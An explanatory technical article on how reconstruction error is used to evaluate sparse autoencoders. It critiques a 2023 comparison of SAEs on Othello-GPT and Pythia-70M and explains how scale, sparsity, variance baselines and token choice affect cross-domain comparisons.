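# Reconstruction loss as a measure for comparing sparse autoencoders on reasoning tasks and natural-language prediction

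## Sparse autoencoders and their reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It takes a vector of these signals and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original vector and this approximation. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by analyzing its internal computations. SAEs are useful for this because a single direction often matches something a person can name, such as apostrophes or Arabic text.

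### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses SAEs to analyze Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations each have 512 numbers.

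Most of the 512 neurons don't stand for a single property of the text, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. On this account, each feature (a property the network represents) corresponds to a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the network uses more directions than the space has dimensions. Only 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the extra ones overlap, and reading off one feature picks up traces of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks but calls it very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

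*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features in one dimension. Let each feature be 0 or 1, and let the network hold the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $h$ is 1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. A readout that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, both appear together on one token in ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout accounts for only half, however rare the features are.

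So overlapping storage can work if few features are present at once and the readout is nonlinear. SAEs assume both.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

Suppose every activation really is a sum of a few directions from some large unknown set. Then one can try to learn the set from activations alone, without knowing in advance what any direction stands for. An SAE does this with two maps. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers,

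$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $z$ has $n$ entries, called latents. There are usually many more latents than $d$, and most of them are zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Together the columns form the dictionary, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses "decoder" and "dictionary" interchangeably. Some papers also call the latents features, which assumes that a latent matches a property the network itself represents, though this needs to be established.

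Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents in a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many latents are in use. In the OpenAI tests without measures to prevent this, up to 90% of the latents stopped activating altogether, which made the reconstruction error substantially worse.

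Training adjusts both maps to make a loss small, averaged over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes using many latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that, for a given training method and dictionary size, one typically cannot make the code sparser without losing accuracy. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches $d$. A reconstruction error therefore means little without the number of latents that produced it. The standard count is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

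L0 is awkward to train on directly because it moves in jumps, so designs differ in how they keep it down:

- The L1 penalty sets $S(z)$ to the sum of the latents' values, so a latent stays active only where it removes more error than it costs.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 by construction and leaves the squared error as the main training loss.
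- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, passes anything above it unchanged, and trains with a penalty on L0 itself by means of an approximate gradient.

*Sparse but Wrong* treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

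The L1 penalty increases with the size of the latents' values as well as the number of active latents, so training shrinks the values and adds some reconstruction error. The SAE could also reduce the penalty without changing its reconstruction by making all its latents smaller and its dictionary directions longer. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every direction's length at 1.

### A reconstruction by hand

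Take a three-dimensional activation, $x = (3, 1, 2)$, and a dictionary of four directions, each of length 1:

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0),\quad d_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8),\quad d_3 = (0, 1, 0),\quad d_4 = (-0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8).$$

To keep the arithmetic short, let the offsets be zero and let the encoder score each latent by multiplying the activation with that latent's own direction, entry by entry, and summing. The scores are 3, 2.2, 1 and −0.2. A TopK encoder with $k = 2$ keeps the first two, so $z = (3,\ 2.2,\ 0,\ 0)$ and L0 on this token is 2. The decoder then gives

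$$\hat{x} = 3\,d_1 + 2.2\,d_2 = (3,\ 1.32,\ 1.76).$$

The differences from the original are 0, −0.32 and 0.24. Their squares are 0, 0.1024 and 0.0576, which add up to a squared error of 0.16. A JumpReLU encoder with all thresholds at 1.5 would give the same result.

Adding the third latent at its score of 1 would raise the error to 1.80, because direction 3 overlaps with direction 2 and the sum would count the shared part twice. Packing directions closely causes this kind of interference, and a trained encoder has to learn weights that avoid it.

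Suppose the same two latents are trained with an L1 penalty, with $\lambda = 0.4$. At the values above, the training loss is 0.16 plus 0.4 times 5.2, or 2.24. Lowering both values by 0.2, to 2.8 and 2.0, raises the squared error to 0.24 but reduces the training loss to 2.16, the minimum for this pair of latents at this $\lambda$. Training therefore favors the lower values even though they reconstruct the input less accurately.

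The 0.16 is the sum of the squared errors over three coordinates. Strictly, the mean squared error (MSE) is their average, about 0.053, but Gao and colleagues use "reconstruction MSE" for the sum. For a 512-dimensional activation, the two conventions differ by a factor of 512, so a reported figure is hard to use without knowing which one it follows.

### Three quantities called "the loss"

In the L1 example, the training objective (2.16) is the reconstruction error (0.24) plus the sparsity penalty, though the two quantities often go by the same name. SAEs trained with different $\lambda$ have training objectives on different scales, so comparing those objectives doesn't show how well either SAE reconstructs.

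The third quantity is the language model's next-token loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. The SAE affects this loss only if researchers replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model on it. The loss then usually rises, and researchers report either the increase itself or "loss recovered", which measures the increase relative to the one caused by deleting the activation.

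Papers on SAEs use "reconstruction loss" for different quantities. *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, an MIT project from December 2023, compares SAEs on a model of the board game Othello with SAEs on Pythia-70M and finds higher errors on Othello. It uses "reconstruction loss" for the whole training objective, including the sparsity penalty, and "MSE loss" in its results tables for the squared error alone. Its "reconstruction score" is calculated from the Othello model's own next-move loss. Cunningham and colleagues, also in 2023, use "reconstruction loss" for the squared error only. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who assumes they mean the same thing will compare different quantities. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends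 reporting reconstruction, sparsity and downstream loss separately.

### Two senses of "reasoning task"

The two models in the MIT project had the same kind of training, although the project's contrast between a reasoning task and "a natural language sequence prediction task" suggests otherwise.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built Othello-GPT, a small language model that treats a game of Othello as a sentence. It has 8 layers, 512-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Training minimised the same next-token loss as for text, with the model predicting each move from the moves before it. The model was not given the rules or trained to win. The larger of its two training sets contains 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World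 Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that Othello-GPT's objective differs from that of AlphaZero, which learned to play strategically.

Othello is distinctive in the computation that prediction requires. Placing a disc flips every enclosed line of the opponent's discs, so the colour of a square depends on the moves since it was first occupied, and the legality of a move depends on those colours. The transcript doesn't record the colours or which moves are legal. A model that predicts legal moves well therefore needs something equivalent to the board, and it is unlikely to get this from memorised games. Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the rate was still only 0.02%.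 Chess models provide a similar test bed, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) supplies more than 500 SAEs for each of the two games.

In this first sense, a "reasoning task" is a game or puzzle that a small model was trained on. The reasoning, if it can be called that, happens inside the model's layers and never appears in its output.

The second sense is step-by-step problem solving that a language model writes out before it answers. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) runs DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, on a set of mathematics problems, once with the written reasoning and once with that part kept empty. It then trains a separate TopK SAE on the activations from each mode. The same model produces both sets of activations, so the difference between them comes from the text it is processing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026),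 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that written reasoning differs from direct answers in vocabulary and style as well as in substance, with words like "Wait", "But" and "Let" recurring. An SAE could therefore reconstruct such activations well or badly mostly because of the vocabulary and style, rather than the reasoning.

Findings about sparse autoencoders do not carry over between games such as Othello and written reasoning such as proofs. An Othello activation has to represent something like a board position, while an activation in the middle of a written proof may be taken at the word "Wait".

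### Why researchers look at reconstruction error first

Ideally, we would check whether an SAE's latents match the network's features. Nobody has a list of those features for a real language model, so the field relies on proxies, as Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Reconstruction error is the most convenient proxy. It requires only the activations and the SAE, with no labels or human judgement, and it takes almost no extra computation because training already calculates it at every step. For comparison, Shi and colleagues put a full pass of SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, at about 110 minutes per SAE on a single graphics card, after two and a half hours of one-time setup. Reconstruction error is also what training minimises, so it seems reasonable to measure how well training reduced it.

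Reconstruction error is also a stable measure. Chanin tracked a range of quality scores over the training of four quite different SAEs, and MSE separated the SAEs more clearly and more stably than any other score. In a harder test, on four variants of a single design with three training runs each, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and 4 of those 7 were reconstruction metrics. Chanin also notes that stability doesn't establish what a score measures, because any arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would look just as reliable.

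That evidence has a further limit when comparing domains. All of Chanin's SAEs in these two tests reconstructed activations from the same layer of the same model, Gemma-2-2B, so a lower error meant a closer copy of the same activations. Comparing Othello with English changes the activations. In the example worked by hand, doubling every number in $x$ would quadruple the squared error, from 0.16 to 0.64, even though the dictionary and the two active latents stay the same. Dividing by the error of a constant guess, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained, corrects for differences in scale but not for differences in L0, training data or how much structure there is to capture. A higher error in one domain therefore doesn't by itself show that the dictionary there is worse.

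## The Othello and Pythia comparison

*Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks* is a December 2023 MIT project by students in a deep learning course. They found that MSE was at least five times higher on Othello-GPT than on Pythia-70M, and concluded that sparse dictionaries suit language better than tasks in which a model has to combine many steps of computation. Two months later, the researchers who had supplied the Pythia half of the comparison announced that their published MSEs were wrong. The corrected values widen the gap, but the students' write-up doesn't give enough information to tell by how much.

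The project was a response to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's article on a one-layer language model. Many of that model's latents matched cues that are easy to separate from the rest of a text, such as Arabic script or HTML. The students suspected that SAEs had done well there because such a simple model relies on these cues. A network that builds up a result over several layers might store it in a more entangled form, which a few directions at a time would capture badly. The students thought Othello, with its hidden board, would be a good test of this.

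### The set-up and the errors

The students trained SAEs on layers 0 to 4 of the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games. They trained none on Pythia-70M and instead used the figures that Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller had published with a set of ready-made dictionaries in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023). To keep the results comparable, they copied Marks and Mueller's settings. One configuration had 8,192 latents (16 per dimension) and an L1 coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.001, and the other had 32,768 latents (64 per dimension) and a coefficient of 0.003.

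These two configurations differ in both size and penalty, so the students added a third Othello run with the smaller dictionary and the higher penalty. The MSEs, as they stood in December 2023, were:

| Layer | Othello, 8,192 latents, λ = 0.001 | Pythia, same settings | Othello, 32,768 latents, λ = 0.003 | Pythia, same settings | Othello, 8,192 latents, λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.056 | 0.749 | 0.090 | 0.954 |
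| 1 | 0.537 | 0.089 | 0.979 | 0.130 | 1.389 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.108 | 1.363 | 0.152 | 1.715 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.135 | 1.673 | 0.211 | 2.038 |
| 4 | 0.744 | 0.148 | 2.601 | 0.222 | 3.057 |

Othello's error is higher than Pythia's at every layer, by a factor of 5.0 to 6.6 in the first configuration and 7.5 to 11.7 in the second.

The extra run separates the effect of the penalty from that of dictionary size, at least for Othello. Tripling the penalty on the smaller dictionary multiplied the error by 2.4 to 4.1. Quadrupling the number of latents at the higher penalty lowered the error by only 15% to 30%.

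The students also varied only the dictionary size on layer 4, from 128 latents to 16,384. The error dropped sharply once the dictionary had more latents than the activation has dimensions. They thought a still larger dictionary might easily recover the lost accuracy, but they were wary because a dictionary full of very narrow latents is harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) splits into several narrower ones as a dictionary grows.

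### The students' explanation

The students argue that a small language model predicts text by adding up many independent cues. Only a few cues apply to any one token, so a few active latents can reconstruct the activation. A model that has learned an algorithm spread across layers may need the whole activation at once for its intermediate results. The students write that for such tasks "the sparsity constraint incurs more of a cost", because limiting the number of active latents then destroys more of the activation.

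The extra run shows only that sparsity considerably worsens reconstruction on Othello. To show that the effect is larger there than on text, the students would have needed the same run on Pythia, but Marks and Mueller had published no dictionary with 8,192 latents and the higher penalty.

A high MSE also doesn't mean that sparse codes must lose the information an Othello model needs. In a later UCLA thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), sparse dictionaries trained directly on the prediction loss kept a 6×6 Othello model's legal-move accuracy at 99.3% to 99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the unmodified model.

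The students' second line of evidence came from inspecting random Othello latents and the boards that activated each one most. They could make no sense of many of these latents, whereas Bricken and colleagues had reported that people could interpret most of theirs. The students didn't score the latents, so this is an impression rather than a measurement.

They then tried two specific hypotheses on layer 4:

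- Some latents might mark where the last move was played, and activate only when it fell in a particular 3×3 area. The data went against this. Most latents activated for moves all over the board, and the few local ones had small values.
- Some latents might anticipate the next move. Here they had more success, and found a group, apparently in the hundreds, that activated only before moves in one or two areas.

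The students' best example was latent 15 in a dictionary of 4,096 latents. The next move fell in one cluster near the bottom of the board on 90% of the boards where the latent's value exceeded 0.001, and on 93% of those where it exceeded 0.01. The students suggested that good strategy and the way the games were generated made some moves easy to predict.

Strategy is an unlikely explanation if these boards came from the synthetic games, whose moves are random. In random play, a latent could reach 90% only on boards where nearly all the legal moves lie in that one cluster. The latent would then track where legal moves remain, which is still a sensible thing for this model to represent. The students don't report how often the next move falls in the cluster when the latent is inactive, so it is hard to say how selective the latent is. This SAE also has 4,096 latents, half as many as the smallest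 one in the tables, so this evidence and the MSEs describe different SAEs.

The students acknowledged that the work was preliminary. They wanted to try more sparsity coefficients and compare more carefully with language models before treating their argument about composition as rigorous. They also said they hadn't managed to interpret any of the more complex Othello latents.

### The correction to the Pythia figures

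On February 7, 2024, Marks and Mueller added a note to their post. The MSEs they had originally reported "were wrong", and the correct ones were much lower. They replaced the figures without explaining the mistake. The old and new values follow a simple pattern, though:

| Layer | 8,192 latents: old | Old, squared | Corrected | 32,768 latents: old | Old, squared | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
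| 0 | 0.056 | 0.0031 | 0.003 | 0.090 | 0.0081 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.0079 | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.0169 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.0117 | 0.011 | 0.152 | 0.0231 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.0182 | 0.018 | 0.211 | 0.0445 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.0219 | 0.022 | 0.222 | 0.0493 | 0.048 |

In nine of the ten cases, the square of the old figure is within about 6% of the new one. The most likely explanation is that the old figures were square roots of the MSE, though Marks and Mueller don't say so.

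The exception is layer 0 of the larger set, where the square is 0.0081 and the corrected figure is 0.0018. Someone may have swapped the last two digits. The dictionary's other statistics also suggest that 0.0018 is too low. It would mean that this dictionary has a smaller error than the 8,192-latent dictionary at the same layer (0.003), despite using about 3 active latents per token instead of 10 and recovering less of the model's loss (94.6% against 98.4%).

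How Marks and Mueller trained their dictionaries gives the inference some further support. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a later paper that they co-wrote, also trains SAEs on Pythia-70M, and its training loss is

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 + \lambda \|f\|_1,$$

where $f$ is the vector of latent values. The first term is the length of the error vector and not its square. Code that printed an unsquared error of this kind under the label "MSE" would produce figures like the old ones.

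### Three estimates of the gap

The corrected Pythia figures can't simply go into the students' table, because it isn't clear from their write-up whether the Othello figures are mean squared errors (MSEs) or the square roots of MSEs. The students copied Marks and Mueller's settings and describe the same kind of buffer, which refills with fresh activations whenever it is half empty, so they may also have used Marks and Mueller's released code or code modelled on it. If they did, their figures could be square roots too. But they describe the reconstruction term of their loss as coming from "the square error", which suggests true MSEs.

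For the smaller dictionaries, the ratio of Othello's error to Pythia's comes out as follows:

| Layer | Both as first published | Othello's figures as roots, squared, over corrected Pythia | Othello's figures as true MSEs, over corrected Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 46 | 123 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 36 | 67 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 43 | 62 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 39 | 46 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 25 | 34 |

At layer 3, for instance, the published ratio is 0.833 / 0.135, or 6.2. Dividing by Pythia's MSE of 0.018 instead gives 39 if 0.833 is a root mean squared error (an MSE of 0.694), or 46 if it is already an MSE. The ratio of 123 at layer 0 is the least reliable because its denominator, the Pythia figure, is 0.003, rounded to a single significant digit.

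The first two columns are compatible. If both sets of figures were square roots, the students' factor of five to seven correctly compared the typical length of the error, and the second column gives the same gap in squared units. In the third case, the students compared an MSE with a square root, so the published ratio has no clear meaning.

On either reading, the correction enlarges the gap in MSE. The choice of reading does affect another of the students' claims, that the difference grows "more drastic" in the sparser configuration. Moving from the first configuration to the second multiplied Pythia's corrected error by 2.1 to 2.4 at layers 1 to 4. If the Othello figures are true MSEs, Othello's error rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 at layers 1 to 3, slightly less than Pythia's, and by 3.5 at layer 4, so the claim would hold only at layer 4. If they are square roots of MSEs, the squared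 error rose by a factor of 3.3 to 4.0 at layers 1 to 3 and 12 at layer 4, and the claim holds at all four layers.

### Other differences between the two sides

Because the error is squared, moderate differences in the scale of the activations can alone produce a factor of 25 or 100. If Othello-GPT's activations were 5 to 11 times as long as Pythia's, SAEs that captured exactly the same share of each would produce the whole range of factors from 25 to 123. The students report neither the length of the activations nor a normalised error.

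The scale of the activations also depends on where in the model they were read. Marks and Mueller used the output of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The students mention reconstructing "the mlp layer", which may well mean the same thing, but they never state the exact site. In these models, the output of one MLP and the running total carried from layer to layer both have 512 numbers, but the values can be much larger in one than in the other.

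If the students summed the squared error over the 512 coordinates while Marks and Mueller averaged it, dividing Othello's figures by 512 would put them below Pythia's corrected figures at every layer. This mismatch is unlikely if both groups used the same code, but the write-up doesn't rule it out.

A more basic difficulty is that the two sides may not have been equally sparse. The students say they had "the same sparsity constraint", but they matched the coefficient $\lambda$, which does not determine L0, the number of active latents per token. In Marks and Mueller's statistics for Pythia, $\lambda$ was 0.001 throughout, but L0 was 10 at layer 0, 45 at layer 1, 62 at layer 2 and about 175 at layers 3 and 4. The students report no L0 for Othello. If their dictionaries used 20 latents per token where Pythia's used 175, one would expect a higher error on Othello whatever the task. The same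 coefficient may also have had a different effect on each side, because a weight of 0.001 balances differently against a squared error than against an unsquared one.

Dictionary size has a similar weakness. Marks and Mueller thought the penalty for their larger dictionaries, with 32,768 latents each, was too high, since most of the latents never activated. Only 12% to 23% were live at layers 0 to 4, against 59% to almost 100% in the smaller dictionaries, which have 8,192 latents each. At four of those five layers, the larger dictionary had fewer live latents than the smaller one (about 5,200 against 7,300 at layer 1, for example). The students don't give the share of live latents in their Othello dictionaries, so the Othello and Pythia dictionaries may also have differed in how many latents were live.

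The training data differed in kind, as the comparison required, and perhaps also in amount. Marks and Mueller trained on about 800 million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. The students report training for 100,000 "epochs", which would normally mean 100,000 passes through the whole dataset. They probably meant steps, since Marks and Mueller's runs lasted 100,000 steps, with one batch of activations per step. The students don't report the batch size or the number of games.

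### Why the error rises with depth

The students also found that error tends to increase from layer to layer. They took this as support for their hypothesis that later layers hold more abstract features, which the SAE has more trouble with. One exception is the first Othello run, where the error falls from 0.833 at layer 3 to 0.744 at layer 4, although it keeps rising in the other two runs.

Marks and Mueller saw the same increase on Pythia and offered an explanation that they credit to Arthur Conmy. Activations get larger in later layers of Pythia models, and larger activations produce larger squared errors. Pythia's corrected MSE rises about sevenfold between layers 0 and 4, and activations only 2.7 times as long would produce that rise if the share captured stayed the same. For the first Othello run, again assuming true MSEs, the rise from layer 0 to layer 3 would need activations 1.5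 times as long.

Variance explained doesn't depend on scale, so it can help separate the two explanations. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller report it in *dictionary_learning* for a later set of Pythia-70M dictionaries. For MLP outputs at layers 0 to 5, the figures are 97%, 85%, 99%, 88%, 92% and 96%. They show no trend across layers, which favours scale as the cause of the original pattern on Pythia. However, L0 in these dictionaries varied from 5 to 160, which weakens this evidence.

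The results differ for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained one SAE per layer on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Variance explained fell from 99.2% at layer 0 to 91.1% at layer 10, then rose to 93.3% at layer 11. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient for every layer. Activations grow with depth in this model too, and the squared error grows faster with them than the L1 penalty does, so a fixed coefficient enforces sparsity less strongly in later layers. L0 did rise, from 12 to a peak of 71, but the SAEs still captured a smaller share of the variance, so the larger activations can't explain the decline.

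Later layers can be harder to reconstruct even after accounting for the size of the activations. This might be because they are more abstract, or because the residual stream holds more information by then, since every layer has added to it. Either way, Bloom's model was trained on ordinary web text, so an error that rises with depth isn't evidence that a model is doing the kind of compositional reasoning the students had in mind.

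### Higher error, clearer latents

Marks and Mueller also had reservations about MSE unrelated to their mistake in reporting it. When they examined latents from both sets, the sparser set's seemed more interpretable, though they said it was hard to tell. Yet that set had higher error at layers 1 to 5, more than twice as high in most cases. They suspected that the other set's good statistics came from a group of latents that activate very often and greatly improve reconstruction but have no particular meaning.

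Three latents from layer 3 of the 8,192-latent set illustrate the difference. One, active on 0.3% of tokens, responds to the line break after the "field of the invention" section of a patent. Another, active on 0.9%, responds to "is" in the phrase "this is". A third, active on 3.5%, responds to a mixture of LaTeX terms, pieces of web addresses and other text with no obvious connection.

After a reader asked what would happen without the frequent latents, Marks deleted every latent in the same dictionary that was active on more than 3.8% of tokens. This removed 2,041 latents, a quarter of the dictionary, and lowered L0 from 175 to just under 40, the same as the sparser dictionary's at that layer. He predicted that the pruned dictionary would be a slightly worse copy of the sparser one, with about 72% of the loss recovered.

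| Layer 3 dictionary | L0 | MSE as first reported | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 latents, complete | 175 | 0.135 | 90.2% |
| 8,192 latents, 2,041 removed | just under 40 | 0.27 | 77.9% |
| 32,768 latents, higher penalty | 40 | 0.211 | 76.5% |

The pruned dictionary's 0.27 is on the old scale, so it is comparable to 0.211, not to the corrected 0.044. If the old figures are square roots of the MSE, 0.27 corresponds to an MSE of about 0.073, about 65% above the sparser dictionary's. Yet the pruned dictionary preserved the model's predictions slightly better. MSE and loss recovered therefore ranked the two dictionaries in opposite orders at equal L0, on the same layer of the same model.

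Marks was surprised by the result, and took it to mean that the frequent latents disproportionately reconstruct parts of the activation that the model doesn't use. The latents were still of some use to the model, since removing them lowered loss recovered by 12 percentage points.

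## Making errors comparable across models and datasets

The Othello and Pythia errors can't show whether sparse dictionaries suit language better, because the two setups may have differed in scale, sparsity and many other respects. A comparison that could show this has to address, in order, the scale of the activations, the baseline for the error, the choice of tokens, the number of active latents, and the size and training of the dictionary.

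### Scale

Multiplying every activation and its reconstruction by $c$ multiplies the MSE by $c^2$, although the SAE is exactly as good as before. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes more than 400 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, notes that raw activation lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. If one layer's activations are 100 times as long as another's, its MSE is 10,000 times as high for the same quality of reconstruction.

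The usual correction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The denominator is the total variance, which is also the error from always returning $\bar{x}$. Scaling the activations by $c$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by $c^2$, so the FVU stays the same. Summing over the 512 coordinates gives the same FVU as averaging over them, as long as the numerator and denominator are treated the same way. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, 1 means no better than always returning $\bar{x}$, and values above 1 are possible.

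Dividing MSE by variance can reverse a ranking. Suppose a game model's activations have a variance of 10 and its SAE has an MSE of 0.7, while a language model's activations have a variance of 0.2 and its SAE has an MSE of 0.02. The game model's MSE is 35 times as high, but its FVU is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the language model, so its SAE captures a larger share of the variance. A factor of 35 is within the range estimated earlier for the Othello gap.

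### When one direction holds most of the variance

FVU weights each direction by its variance, so it can mislead when one direction has nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is "massive activations", very large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens and draw the model's attention to those tokens.

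Let $w_1$ be that direction's share of the variance. The FVU then splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero and the reported FVU is about $(1-w_1)$ times the FVU on everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total.

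This matters for comparisons because $w_1$ varies between models. It is 0.97 in GPT-2 and 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B. If an SAE on each left 20% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, the FVU would be about 0.006 for GPT-2 and 0.06 for Gemma-2-9B. This tenfold difference would come entirely from $w_1$. Three of the four Pythia models in the study have a $w_1$ between 0.93 and 0.97. None of the ten models studied is a game-playing model, so anyone comparing Othello-GPT with a language model would have to measure $w_1$ in both and report the FVU with the dominant direction removed.

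The dominant direction can also make the SAE itself worse. When Delisle and Tan removed it from the SAE's input and added it back to the output, the error on the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested, with the same number of active latents.

### The choice of mean

The denominator also depends on which tokens the mean is taken over. Suppose a researcher runs prose and mathematics through the same model. Within each domain the activations have a variance of 1, the two domain means are 2 apart, and the SAE's squared error is 0.2 in both. Measured against its own mean, each domain has an FVU of 0.2. If the researcher pools equal numbers of tokens from both, the overall mean lies halfway between the two domain means, which adds 1 to the average squared distance from the mean. The denominator becomes 2 and the FVU drops to 0.1,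 although the reconstructions are no better. The pooled FVU is lower because it counts the difference between prose and mathematics as explained variance, and a single latent can capture that difference.

Taking the mean from one domain and the activations from another has a similar effect. Delisle and Tan use the mean of the training data, which is harmless when the evaluation data are of the same kind. On other data, the denominator grows by the squared distance between the two means. A comparison between domains needs a separate mean for each domain, computed over the same tokens as the error.

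*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) defines FVU slightly differently, as $\text{Var}(x-\hat{x})/\text{Var}(x)$. This version leaves out any error that is the same on every token, because adding a constant doesn't change a variance. For example, if the activations have a variance of 1 and the squared error is 0.2, half of it from a constant offset, the standard FVU is 0.2 and this one is 0.1. The decoder's bias can remove most of such an offset on the training data, so the two versions should nearly agree there. They may diverge on other kinds of data, where the mean activation is different.

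### Ratios of averages and averages of ratios

FVU divides the total error by the total variance. Averaging ratios calculated separately for each token or coordinate can give a very different result.

For example, an SAE might reconstruct ten tokens with a squared error of 0.3 each. Nine of the tokens have a squared distance of 1 from the mean, and the tenth has a squared distance of 91. The ratio of averages is 0.3 divided by 10, or 0.03. The average of the ten ratios is 0.27, because it gives the outlier the same weight as each of the other tokens. The second figure better reflects how well the SAE reconstructs a typical token, but a token very close to the mean has a tiny denominator, so its ratio can dominate the average.

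Averaging the ratio of error to variance over coordinates causes a similar discrepancy. If one coordinate has a variance of 99 and an error of 0.99, and another has a variance of 1 and an error of 0.5, the standard FVU is about 0.015, while the average of the two ratios is 0.255. Rotating the axes of the activation space also changes the per-coordinate average but not the standard FVU. Both conventions are in use. For example, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) average across dimensions in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* when they report how well one vector predicts another.

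Rescaling the activations beforehand can have the same effect as changing the average. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before training and before measuring the error, which keeps long activations from getting extra weight. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by a single constant, so the long ones still dominate. Both report squared error divided by the squared error of the constant guess, but they weight tokens differently.

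### Which tokens count

Gao and colleagues found that activations at the first position of a sequence in GPT-2 small had norms more than ten times as large as those at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last one, and were extremely easy to reconstruct. These activations add a lot to the denominator of the FVU and little to the numerator, and the first position makes up a larger fraction of a short sequence.

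Suppose the first token has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and no error, and every other token has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.2. The FVU is 0.18 in sequences of 1,024 tokens but 0.07 in sequences of 60 tokens, the length of a full game of Othello, even though the SAE reconstructs the other tokens equally well in both cases.

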